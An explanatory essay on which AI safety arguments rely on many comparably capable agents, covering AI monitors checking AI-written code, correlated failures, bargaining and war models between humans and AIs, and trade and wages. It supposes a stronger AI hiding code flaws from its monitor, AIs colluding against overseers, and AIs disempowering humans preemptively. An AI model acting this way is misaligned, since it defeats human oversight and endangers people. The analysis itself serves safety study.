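# Which AI safety arguments depend on many comparably capable agents

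## What does it mean for a safety argument to depend on many comparable agents?

Many arguments about how to keep AI from causing serious harm rely on a balance of power. One is that people and AI systems will keep trading because each side has something the other wants. Another is that one AI system will expose another that misbehaves. A third is that rival companies and states will stop any one of them from taking over. All three require several parties with roughly equal capabilities. If one party becomes far more capable than the others, such an argument can stop working even though nobody has refuted it.

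Code review at AI companies is a concrete case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are passing their research work to AI. At Anthropic, the company's own AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase as of November 2026. Other AI systems monitor the company's AI and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

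Suppose the AI that writes the code becomes far more capable than the AI that monitors it. The monitor still raises flags, but the writer can now produce flaws too subtle for it to recognise. If the writer has some reason to hide a flaw, it can probably predict what the monitor looks for. A week with few flags could then mean that the code is clean or that the monitor can't recognise its flaws. Reading transcripts doesn't show which is true, because people read only the ones the monitor flagged.

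The arrangement can also fail when the two systems are equally capable. A monitor that is a copy of the writer will tend to overlook the same mistakes, and even a very capable monitor is useless if it has no reason to report what it finds.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Pistillo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved because companies have not yet found a clear method for training models that reliably do this.

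A frontier lab is a company that builds frontier AI. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability together with the systems built on them.

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. The word "agent" on its own is broader and covers any party that acts on goals, whether a person, an AI system, a company or a state.

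### Plurality, parity and independence

Plurality means that there are several separate agents and none controls the others. Parity means that the agents an argument relies on are roughly equally capable. Independence is how much agents differ in their errors, goals and information, so that one can catch what another misses or hides.

Number, comparable capability and independence are separate conditions, though a phrase like "a world with many AIs" can blur them. A thousand copies of one model are numerous and equally capable, but not independent. Copies are also cheap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Humans checking a far stronger AI are independent of it but less capable. They have their own goals and make their own kinds of mistakes, so they are about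 as independent a check as possible, but they may still be unable to follow what the AI is doing.

Whether AI systems count as many depends on whom they are meant to restrain. Two different systems on one company's servers may check each other well enough, but they are a poor check on the company, which can retrain or shut down both.

In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), KatjaGrace (2014) points out that copies of one very capable AI may work for different parties across society, in which case they don't form a single strategic unit. These copies have different goals and information but the same errors. They might help stop one company from seizing power, but they would do little about a flaw that the model itself can't detect.

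Independence is hard to judge from outside. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure it for a pair of systems, one that builds software and one that checks it. For each task *x*, let *b(x)* be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw and *t(x)* the chance that the checker misses that flaw. If chance alone links the two on any given task, then across all tasks:

P(a flaw escapes) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

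E is the average over tasks. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the checker tends to fail on the same tasks as the builder. People who add a second check usually account for the product but forget the covariance.

Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in one task in ten and the checker misses one flaw in ten. If their weak spots are unrelated, one task in a hundred ends with an undetected flaw. If their weak spots are exactly the same tenth of tasks, the checker misses every flaw the builder makes, so one task in ten ends with an undetected flaw. The checker then doesn't help the company, although it would still catch 90% of flaws that a tester planted at random. Ghanem's measure divides the actual rate of undetected flaws by the rate that independence would predict. It equals 1 for an independent pair, 10 in this example when the weak spots are identical, and less than 1 when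 the checker is strongest where the builder is weak.

Agents with separate origins can still fail together. Ghanem cites an experiment in which the software researchers Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of AI models is. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that "two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor." It says that it helps to have a source of evidence that the monitored system cannot influence, such as a log it cannot write to.

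### A reason to act in people's interest

Many equal, independent agents could all be indifferent to people. An argument from balance therefore also depends on at least some of the agents that check the others having a reason to act in people's interest.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine superintelligences, meaning AI systems far beyond humans at any cognitive work, that each have a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be. They think the second outcome is likely to be safer, because the aligned systems can advocate for people, and people may have some influence as members of a coalition. They concede that humanity could still become a casualty of long wars between the AIs.

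The thought experiment depends heavily on the systems being independent. If twenty systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is about 12%, but if all twenty are copies of one model, it is 90%, the same as for a single system.

The argument also depends on the aligned tenth being able to withstand the other systems, and sources disagree about whether it could. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise the whole system, so peace probably requires every advanced AI to expect a loss from trying. The paper extends this conjecture from a proof about one AI facing one human authority. According to the essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the answer depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If attack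 is much easier, one misaligned system can do immense damage and might take over. If defence keeps pace, a high enough share of aligned systems can contain a rogue one, much as societies contain their criminals. A tenth may well be too small a share.

The reason can be an incentive rather than alignment. For example, a company might expose a rival's dangerous product to win customers, but such a reason lasts only as long as the incentive does.

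### Four balances

"Comparably capable" means little until one says who has to be comparable to whom. The arguments rely on four different balances.

One comparison is between humans and AIs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that the two will stay on good terms because they need each other. In Mohseni's model, people have only two possible sources of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI may depend on something they supply, or they may be able to impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes, and argues separately, that both kinds of leverage weaken as AI grows more capable.

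The code-review case involves the balance between AIs and other AIs. In principle, the people may be far weaker than any of the systems, provided that the systems are similarly capable and some of them report honestly. It is disputed whether they would report honestly or collude, meaning cooperate against the people who rely on them to check one another.

Companies and states also balance one another. The hope is that no developer or government can impose its will on the rest, because others have AI nearly as good or can retaliate in some other way. This requires rivals who can counter the leader, but again people don't have to be as capable as AI.

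The last balance is between citizens and their rulers. Mohseni summarises an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. On that view, a government that can run its offices and army on AI needs its citizens' consent less, even if every citizen is as capable as before.

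These balances can fail separately. If five companies owned equally good AI systems, each far beyond any human, the companies would hold one another in check, but ordinary people would have no control over any of them. A failure in one balance can also cause another to fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to reach superintelligence first and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The paper objects that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States, and that the plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war.

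### Unipolar and multipolar worlds

The terms unipolar, bipolar and multipolar come from the study of international relations. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains that they describe a world with one centre of power, two, or more. Writers on AI mostly take their usage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They call a world unipolar if one agent holds decisive power, and often call it multipolar if more than one does. The agents may be AI systems as well as states.

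The book uses two further terms to describe how a world might become unipolar and stay that way. The first is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether a technology provides this advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. The advantage can also be hard to recognise. Readers discussing KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether the United States had it in 1945, when only it had atomic bombs. One objected that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion.

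The holder of such an advantage might go on to create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, so counting AI systems or companies cannot show that a world is multipolar. That depends on whether any of them could resist the agency at the top.

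Bostrom does not regard a singleton as bad in itself. A good one could end arms races, which a world of independent powers may be unable to do. He also thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, so there is reason to find out which safety arguments would still hold under one.

### The replacement test

Authors seldom say that their argument depends on many comparably capable agents. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for building safer AI are "implicitly multi-agent". According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, much recent writing about the economy after human-level AI assumes many independent AIs, sometimes without saying so.

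To test whether a safety argument depends on many comparable agents, one can write it out in steps, replace the roughly equal agents with one dominant agent, and look for the first step that no longer follows.

The claim that people will be able to live on what they own after AI has taken over most work depends on someone enforcing property rights. If one dominant AI replaces the many traders, that step fails, and according to the essay, people then hold property at that AI's whim. In the code-review case, the step that fails is the monitor recognising the flaw, so the company no longer learns that it should switch the writer off, even though it may still be able to.

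Bostrom in effect applied the test to states. When one state ruins its economy, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people may leave, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. If a single bad world order replaced the many states, all of these protections would disappear at once, because each depends on the existence of other states.

Some safety arguments do not depend on many comparably capable agents. Ghanem lists formal verification, in which software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, among the methods that can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. The program that checks the proof applies fixed rules regardless of how the proof was found, so the check still works if the system writing the proofs becomes vastly more capable than everything around it. The check cannot show whether the specification itself is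 right, and Ghanem leaves that judgement to people.

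## Why would a stronger party keep a bargain with a weaker one?

One reason to keep an agreement is that the other side can punish you for breaking it. That reason disappears if you become so strong that they no longer can. Several philosophers concluded that justice, or at least a stable peace, requires rough equality of power. Political scientists later built a model of war that can be used to quantify the same worry.

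### Rough equality as a condition of justice

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thinks this equality first leads to war. Two people who want the same thing both have some hope of getting it, and since neither can trust the other, the safest course is to strike first. But equality also gives everyone a reason to stop fighting, because nobody is secure while the war lasts, "how strong or wise soever he be". Each person therefore has reason to give up the right to do as they like, provided that others do the same. People then keep their promises because they fear what will happen if they break them.

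An agent that no plot or alliance could kill would lack this reason to keep a bargain, because it would already be secure and have nothing to fear from breaking its word.

In *Of Justice*, a section of the second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume imagines creatures that live among us and can reason, but are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. He thought that the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would hold their possessions only with our "permission." *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that this condition of equality was new. In the earlier *Treatise*, Hume had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. The equality he added concerns only the power to hurt back.

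Two twentieth-century philosophers kept a version of the condition. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) describes the circumstances in which questions of justice arise, including moderate scarcity and powers similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to derive morality from what self-interested agents would rationally agree to. Koons (1994) sets out two conditions that Gauthier's argument needs. First, everyone must be worse off when all act unjustly than when all act justly. Second, the agents must be "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of telling how another makes decisions, and so whether it is the sort that keeps agreements. A party strong enough to take whatever it wants may well fail the first condition, because it is no worse off when everyone acts unjustly.

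### Duties that do not rest on bargaining

One reply is that duties to the weak never came from bargaining. Fear of retaliation isn't why parents feed their babies. Hume partly agrees, since he thinks a sense of humanity restrains us where justice doesn't. Rawls goes further and bases justice itself on the principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know how strong or intelligent they are and so can't use either to get better terms. He also holds that political bargaining cannot take away the rights that justice secures.

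The reply may be correct as ethics and still provide little safety, because a duty only restrains those who care about it. People could rely on that duty only if an AI valued their interests or rights for their own sake, and kept doing so when nobody could penalise it. Mild kindness would probably not be enough. In Hume's example, the weak creatures get gentle treatment but have no property and no say in how they live.

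Values that would lead a stronger AI to keep its bargains are also hard to confirm in advance. As long as people can punish an AI, one that keeps its word on principle may behave exactly like one that keeps it out of fear. Hume's own historical example is discouraging too. He wrote that Europeans were so much more powerful than Native Americans that they imagined themselves free of all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in their treatment of them. Relying on an AI's values replaces the assumption of parity with the assumption that alignment has worked.

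### What each side can get without fighting

A stronger party with no such values may still prefer a deal, because fighting uses up resources. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) builds a model on this observation.

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, whoever wins. On average, then, war is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If they instead agree that A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest, both do better than they would by fighting whenever

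*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the two sides' combined cost of war. So as long as fighting costs something, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.

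Suppose that war costs each side 0.1. The range of possible deals then moves with the odds:

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the stronger side would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the last row, fighting is worth −0.05 to the weaker side, so it would rather accept nothing than fight. The stronger side expects 0.85 from war, so it would fight rather than accept an equal split. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it gives the weaker side at most 0.15, and nothing if the stronger side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

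Therefore, only the two bargaining parties have to be comparable, in how much each could gain or destroy in a fight. When they are not, the weaker side's threat to fight fails first. In this example, it fails once the weaker side's chance of winning drops to 0.1, equal to its cost of fighting.

Even 0.15 is probably too high an estimate of the most the weaker side could hold. Two thirds of it comes from the stronger side's losses from a war, which are likely to shrink as the gap in power widens. If those losses fell to 0.01, the weaker side could hold at most 0.06.

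Equality doesn't guarantee peace either. Two evenly matched sides may disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, each holds out for a share of at least 0.6, and no split gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational sides would disagree in this way only if each had private information, and that talking may not help because both gain from bluffing. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had good reasons for its estimate but couldn't share them, because Russia wouldn't have had grounds to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

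A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose two sides are equally strong, and whichever attacks first would win with probability 0.65. Each side then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to accept peace, and the two shares again add up to more than the whole prize.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war.

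### Why a rising power's promises may fail

The discussion so far has assumed fixed odds. When the odds are changing, a deal can fail because one side will later be able and willing to break it, which is called a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several versions of this problem.

The numbers above can show how it works. Let there be a prize of 1 in each of ten periods. A war decides who gets all the remaining prizes, and it costs each side 0.1 for every period that remains. One side has even odds now, but from the second period on its chance of winning will be only 0.05. Its choices are:

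- fight now: 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4.0
- wait: at most 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35

The second figure assumes that the rising side gives up the whole first prize and then concedes as much as it ever would, but waiting is still much worse than fighting.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal. War leaves each with an expected 4.0, while an equal split would give each 5. To match what the declining side can get by fighting, the rising side would have to hand over the first prize and then a third of each of the other nine. It can promise this, but the declining side knows that once the rising side is strong, it will have no reason to give more than 0.15.

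Powell's general condition is that war follows when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is the total to be divided minus what the two sides together could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. The amount the rising side could secure by fighting goes from 4.0 to 7.65, a shift of 3.65, which is more than the surplus, so the condition holds.

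Nobody in this example is misinformed or changes goals. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about Russia's growing army, although Fearon doubts that this worry alone was enough to cause the war.

Whether the declining side has a reason to attack depends heavily on how fast its power falls. Suppose its power falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as before, but by only 0.05 per period. It could now get as much as 5.95 in total by waiting, compared with 4.0 by fighting, and it never does better by attacking later. The slow decline therefore removes the reason for war, although the declining side still gets at most 0.15 in the last period. If its power instead drops all at once in the second period, it does better by attacking before the drop if its power will fall below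 about 0.23.

Powell also describes how war can occur even when the odds of winning aren't changing, because keeping up enough force to deter an opponent year after year may cost more than trying to eliminate it once. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. This suggests that a weak party that can still do some damage may be in more danger than a harmless one, because the stronger party has to keep paying to guard against it.

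### Would humans and AIs reach a deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein, a coauthor of *The Polarity Problem*, applies the bargaining model to people and AI systems. Goldstein considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. They wouldn't need their own state to fight, since they could wage a civil or guerrilla war inside existing states. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk. Goldstein says the model doesn't apply to much stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills. Goldstein therefore assumes rough parity, and even then finds a significant chance of war.

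One obstacle to a bargain is that each side's chance of winning a war is hard to estimate. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. The AIs might have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Those who think AI will always be docile will put their own chance of winning at 1 and won't see AI as a party to bargain with.

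This danger remains even when one side is much stronger. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and the AIs correctly put their chance of winning at 0.95. If people put their own chance above 0.25, there is no deal that both sides would accept.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift towards AIs. Models improve as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better ones. The last two could make the shift fast, which is the dangerous case in Powell's analysis. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies similar reasoning to rival states, one of which is close to building superintelligence.

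Some deals would shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would give the AI a limited gain in power. This seems too pessimistic. Powell discusses Fearon's result that states can bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger without going to war, as long as each small concession changes the chance of winning only slightly. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, fighting is certain only if a single concession changes that chance by at least 0.25. People might therefore be able to grant self-improvement in steps, if each step is small enough. An off-switch is harder to divide, because it either works or it doesn't.

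Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war would spread once it began. Enemies often limit a war through focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's model of the choice between limited and total war, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Both do best under mutual restraint, but a side that expects the other to wage total war should do the same.

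Focal points usually need some symmetry. An army may spare the enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Fearon doubts that two states would fail to solve a pure coordination problem of this type, since they could talk. Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest where AIs have nothing equivalent to what people want them to spare, because talking wouldn't help there.

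### Which remedies need parity?

Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily relevant capabilities, more research on how AI systems work internally, war games, and AIs that weigh evidence as people do. All of these would help the two sides agree on the odds of winning a war. They could prevent a war however unequal the sides are, but they wouldn't get people better terms of peace. If both sides agree that people would win one war in twenty, people can't demand much.

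Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, including a ban on AIs improving AIs, address the commitment problem. They only have to slow the shift in power to remove the motive for a preventive war. But people could no longer enforce the limits against AIs that had become far more capable than them, so the limits would have to start early and stay in place. People would keep their bargaining power if the limits stopped growth near parity, but would gradually lose it, without a war, if the limits only slowed growth.

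The proposals for focal points depend on parity much more directly. Goldstein suggests a clear line between civilian and military AIs, and perhaps a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica. Another idea, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, is a published list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. The list deters an attack on a city only if people can destroy the matching cluster in return. Similarly, a border around Antarctica would restrain a powerful AI only if the AI stood to lose something by crossing it.

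Goldstein also recommends trade and property rights for AIs, which would give both sides more to lose from war. Another of Goldstein's recommendations is democratic institutions that include AIs, because democracies almost never fight one another. The evidence for the democratic proposal comes from human states, and it applies poorly to a state in which some voters could overrule everyone else by force.

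A more direct remedy would be to make promises binding. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give up or limit some of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. AIs might have further options. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) mentions interpretability tools that could make an AI's commitments verifiable, and successor systems that follow an auditable specification. If these worked, they would provide the translucency that Gauthier's argument needs, and a stronger party could make a promise that a weaker one had reason to believe. But people would have to be able to understand the evidence, and the AI would have to be unable to undo the commitment afterwards.

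The timing of a commitment would also matter. In the ten-period example, if the rising side could bind itself at the start to hand over the first prize and then 0.34 in every later period, the declining side would get 4.06 and the rising side 5.94. Each expects only 4.0 from war. After power has shifted, the rising side can get 7.65 by fighting, so it no longer has a reason to make the offer.

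## Does trade protect humans once AI is better at everything?

An AI that people could no longer punish might still want to trade with them. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Some writers conclude that people will keep their jobs however capable AI becomes, and a few conclude that trade will also keep people safe. Ricardo's result is sound, but it rests on assumptions that might not hold for a very capable AI.

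### A worked example

Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour on designs or on meals:

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 designs |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 design |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, which means that they give up less other work to cook a meal.

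Humans and the AI both gain if a meal trades for between 1 and 10 designs. If it trades for 5, a person who cooks for an hour gets 5 designs instead of making 1, and the AI gives up 5 designs for a meal instead of the 10 it would give up by cooking the meal itself.

Now suppose that the person's land and energy could run hardware that makes 50 designs an hour. Trading with the person gains the AI at most 9 designs an hour, and even forcing the person to cook for nothing would gain it only 10. Taking the land and energy gains it 50, so taking beats trading unless the AI loses a very large number of designs in the seizure itself. Even if it lost a million, it would come out ahead of trading at a price of 5 after about two and a half years.

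Greater capability doesn't remove the problem. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster at both tasks, it still gives up 10 designs to make a meal, so an hour of the person's work is worth no more than before, but the same land now yields 50,000 designs an hour. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster at design alone, it gives up 10,000 designs to make a meal, and the person could get nearly that many for one. Defenders of trade have this case in mind, but the land again yields 50,000 designs an hour.

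### What the theorem takes for granted

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains the assumption about property. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal can each make their own cloth and wine. Either can refuse to trade, so trade has to leave both at least as well off as they would be without it. In the post's hypothetical, a dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still have the Portuguese make whatever they are relatively best at, but because they could no longer refuse, whether they gained from this would depend on the dictator's wishes.

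Trade must also be worth the effort of arranging it. In the worked example, the AI saves at most about 32 seconds of its own time on each meal it buys. If explaining the order and checking the food takes longer than that, it will cook for itself. An AI 1,000 times faster at both tasks would save about a thirtieth of a second. One reader of the post compares such a helper to a toddler who offers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients, and whose help might leave you worse off even if it were free.

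The theorem also assumes a fixed number of workers on each side. In Ricardo's example, Portugal couldn't take the land and food that supported English weavers and use them to support more Portuguese weavers. An AI, or the company that owns it, can run more AI workers by building a data centre where people used to live or farm.

### Ants and horses

Grace (2023) thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want, and because an ant may not be able to remember a commitment for five minutes. Critics often say that AI will no more trade with people than people trade with ants, but Grace thinks this comparison gets the reason wrong. Ants could provide useful services that people can't get by force. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, so for $5 a day it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria. It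 could also clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, which people find much harder to reach.

AI can talk to people, so this barrier wouldn't apply. Even a person with no useful skills could accept payment for moving out of the way. Ants can do things that people can't, though, while AI may eventually do everything people can. Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if they could communicate. The comparison is good evidence that a vast difference in power doesn't rule out trade, but it gives people little reason to expect much pay.

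Horses are a harder case, because people could communicate with them well enough to use them for work. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asks where the theory fails for draft horses, many of which went to slaughter as tractors replaced them. A reader of the post puts the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

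One answer is that horses never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't leave. Another, from economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is that horses took up urban land for stables and human time for their care, and both had more profitable uses once motor vehicles arrived. Feed wasn't the main problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that AI is unlikely to replace people the way engines replaced horses. Engines were a nearly perfect substitute for horses, but AI isn't a perfect substitute for people. Unlike horses, people can also use new machines to become more productive. And people own the AIs, so they will spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make.

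The claim about substitutes is a forecast of how far AI will progress, so it can't settle what happens once AI can do everything. A better reply is that people, unlike horses, own nearly everything and could become rich from AI without working. But their comfort would then depend on their property being secure, and hardly at all on demand for their labour.

### Trade, wages and safety

People who appeal to comparative advantage often conflate three claims: that AI and people will be able to trade, that people will earn enough from trade to live on, and that trade will deter AI from attacking them.

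In the worked example, the two sides can trade because a meal costs them different amounts, but the person may not earn enough to live on. Cooking pays at most 10 designs an hour, while the land and energy that keep the person alive would rent for up to 50. A cook who owned land could rent it out, but one who had to rent land couldn't afford to live. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that comparative advantage doesn't determine the level of wages, the number of jobs, or who gets the gains.

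Deterrence depends on a different comparison, between what the AI would lose by attacking and what it would gain. Even if the AI paid humans a high wage, it might have a strong motive to attack if taking over would let it stop paying.

The three claims therefore require different degrees of parity. Trade can happen without parity, provided the stronger side respects the weaker side's right to refuse. People can earn a living wage only if they can produce about as much as machines from the same scarce resources. Deterrence requires people to be strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, or useful enough that the AI would lose a lot without them.

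### Would human work still pay a living wage?

Smith's post on Noahpinion explains how trade might protect humans. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor gives up $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job. Smith thinks building more AI wouldn't change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly argues that limited computing power will force AI to specialise, leaving people to concentrate on judgement, physical presence and improvisation.

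The argument works because people don't run on computer chips, but they do need energy and land, as data centres do. Smith accepts that if AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, other people might not be able to afford food. In a 2026 introduction to the post, Smith says many readers had missed this condition, and favours laws to stop AI from using too much of the land and energy that people need. Smith also suspects that chips will remain the tighter limit, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

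Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

*Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *L* labour and *K* capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

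wage = *a* × *A* × *L*<sup>*a*−1</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

An AGI that can do any job counts as labour. Since *a* is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless something else grows. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by 60%. The wage stays the same if capital also grows tenfold, but it could fall quickly if developers can add AGIs much faster than people can build capital such as railways.

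Land can't grow this way. Suppose land's exponent in the formula is 0.1 and capital's is 0.3. If labour and capital both grow a millionfold, the wage falls by three quarters, and technology has to become four times as productive to restore it.

Barnett thinks it's plausible that technology will keep up with the growing number of AGIs for many years, since AGIs would also speed up invention. But invention can't continue at the same rate forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AGIs pushes wages down. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarcer. With AGIs, wages can fall to the cost of the energy needed to run one, which may be less than a person needs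 to survive.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The model doesn't produce these numbers. The argument from physical limits doesn't imply a clear date, so a wage collapse within 20 years would probably require physical capital to lag far behind AGI.

In an earlier post, Tabarrok had used history to argue the opposite. Workers have received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks of 1800. The least skilled workers also earned more, even as growing populations and better transport made them compete with many more people who were better at everything. This is good evidence that automating many tasks need not ruin wages, but weaker evidence about AGI, because employers can't copy skilled workers as they could AGI. A skilled worker also takes about twenty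 years to raise and needs about as much food as an unskilled one.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than they seem to, since for both the outcome depends on which input is scarce. Barnett observes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while the supply of land is fixed. A shortage of chips could therefore protect wages for some time, before a shortage of land or energy takes its place.

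Falling wages wouldn't have to make people poor. Barnett notes that people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. They would then depend on others to keep making those payments.

### Can trade deter an attack?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that trade can protect humans even then, if the law lets AIs trade on their own behalf. At present an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will take the developer's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disempower people first.

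Their model treats humans and AIs as two players. An attack by humans can mean shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The payoffs are:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

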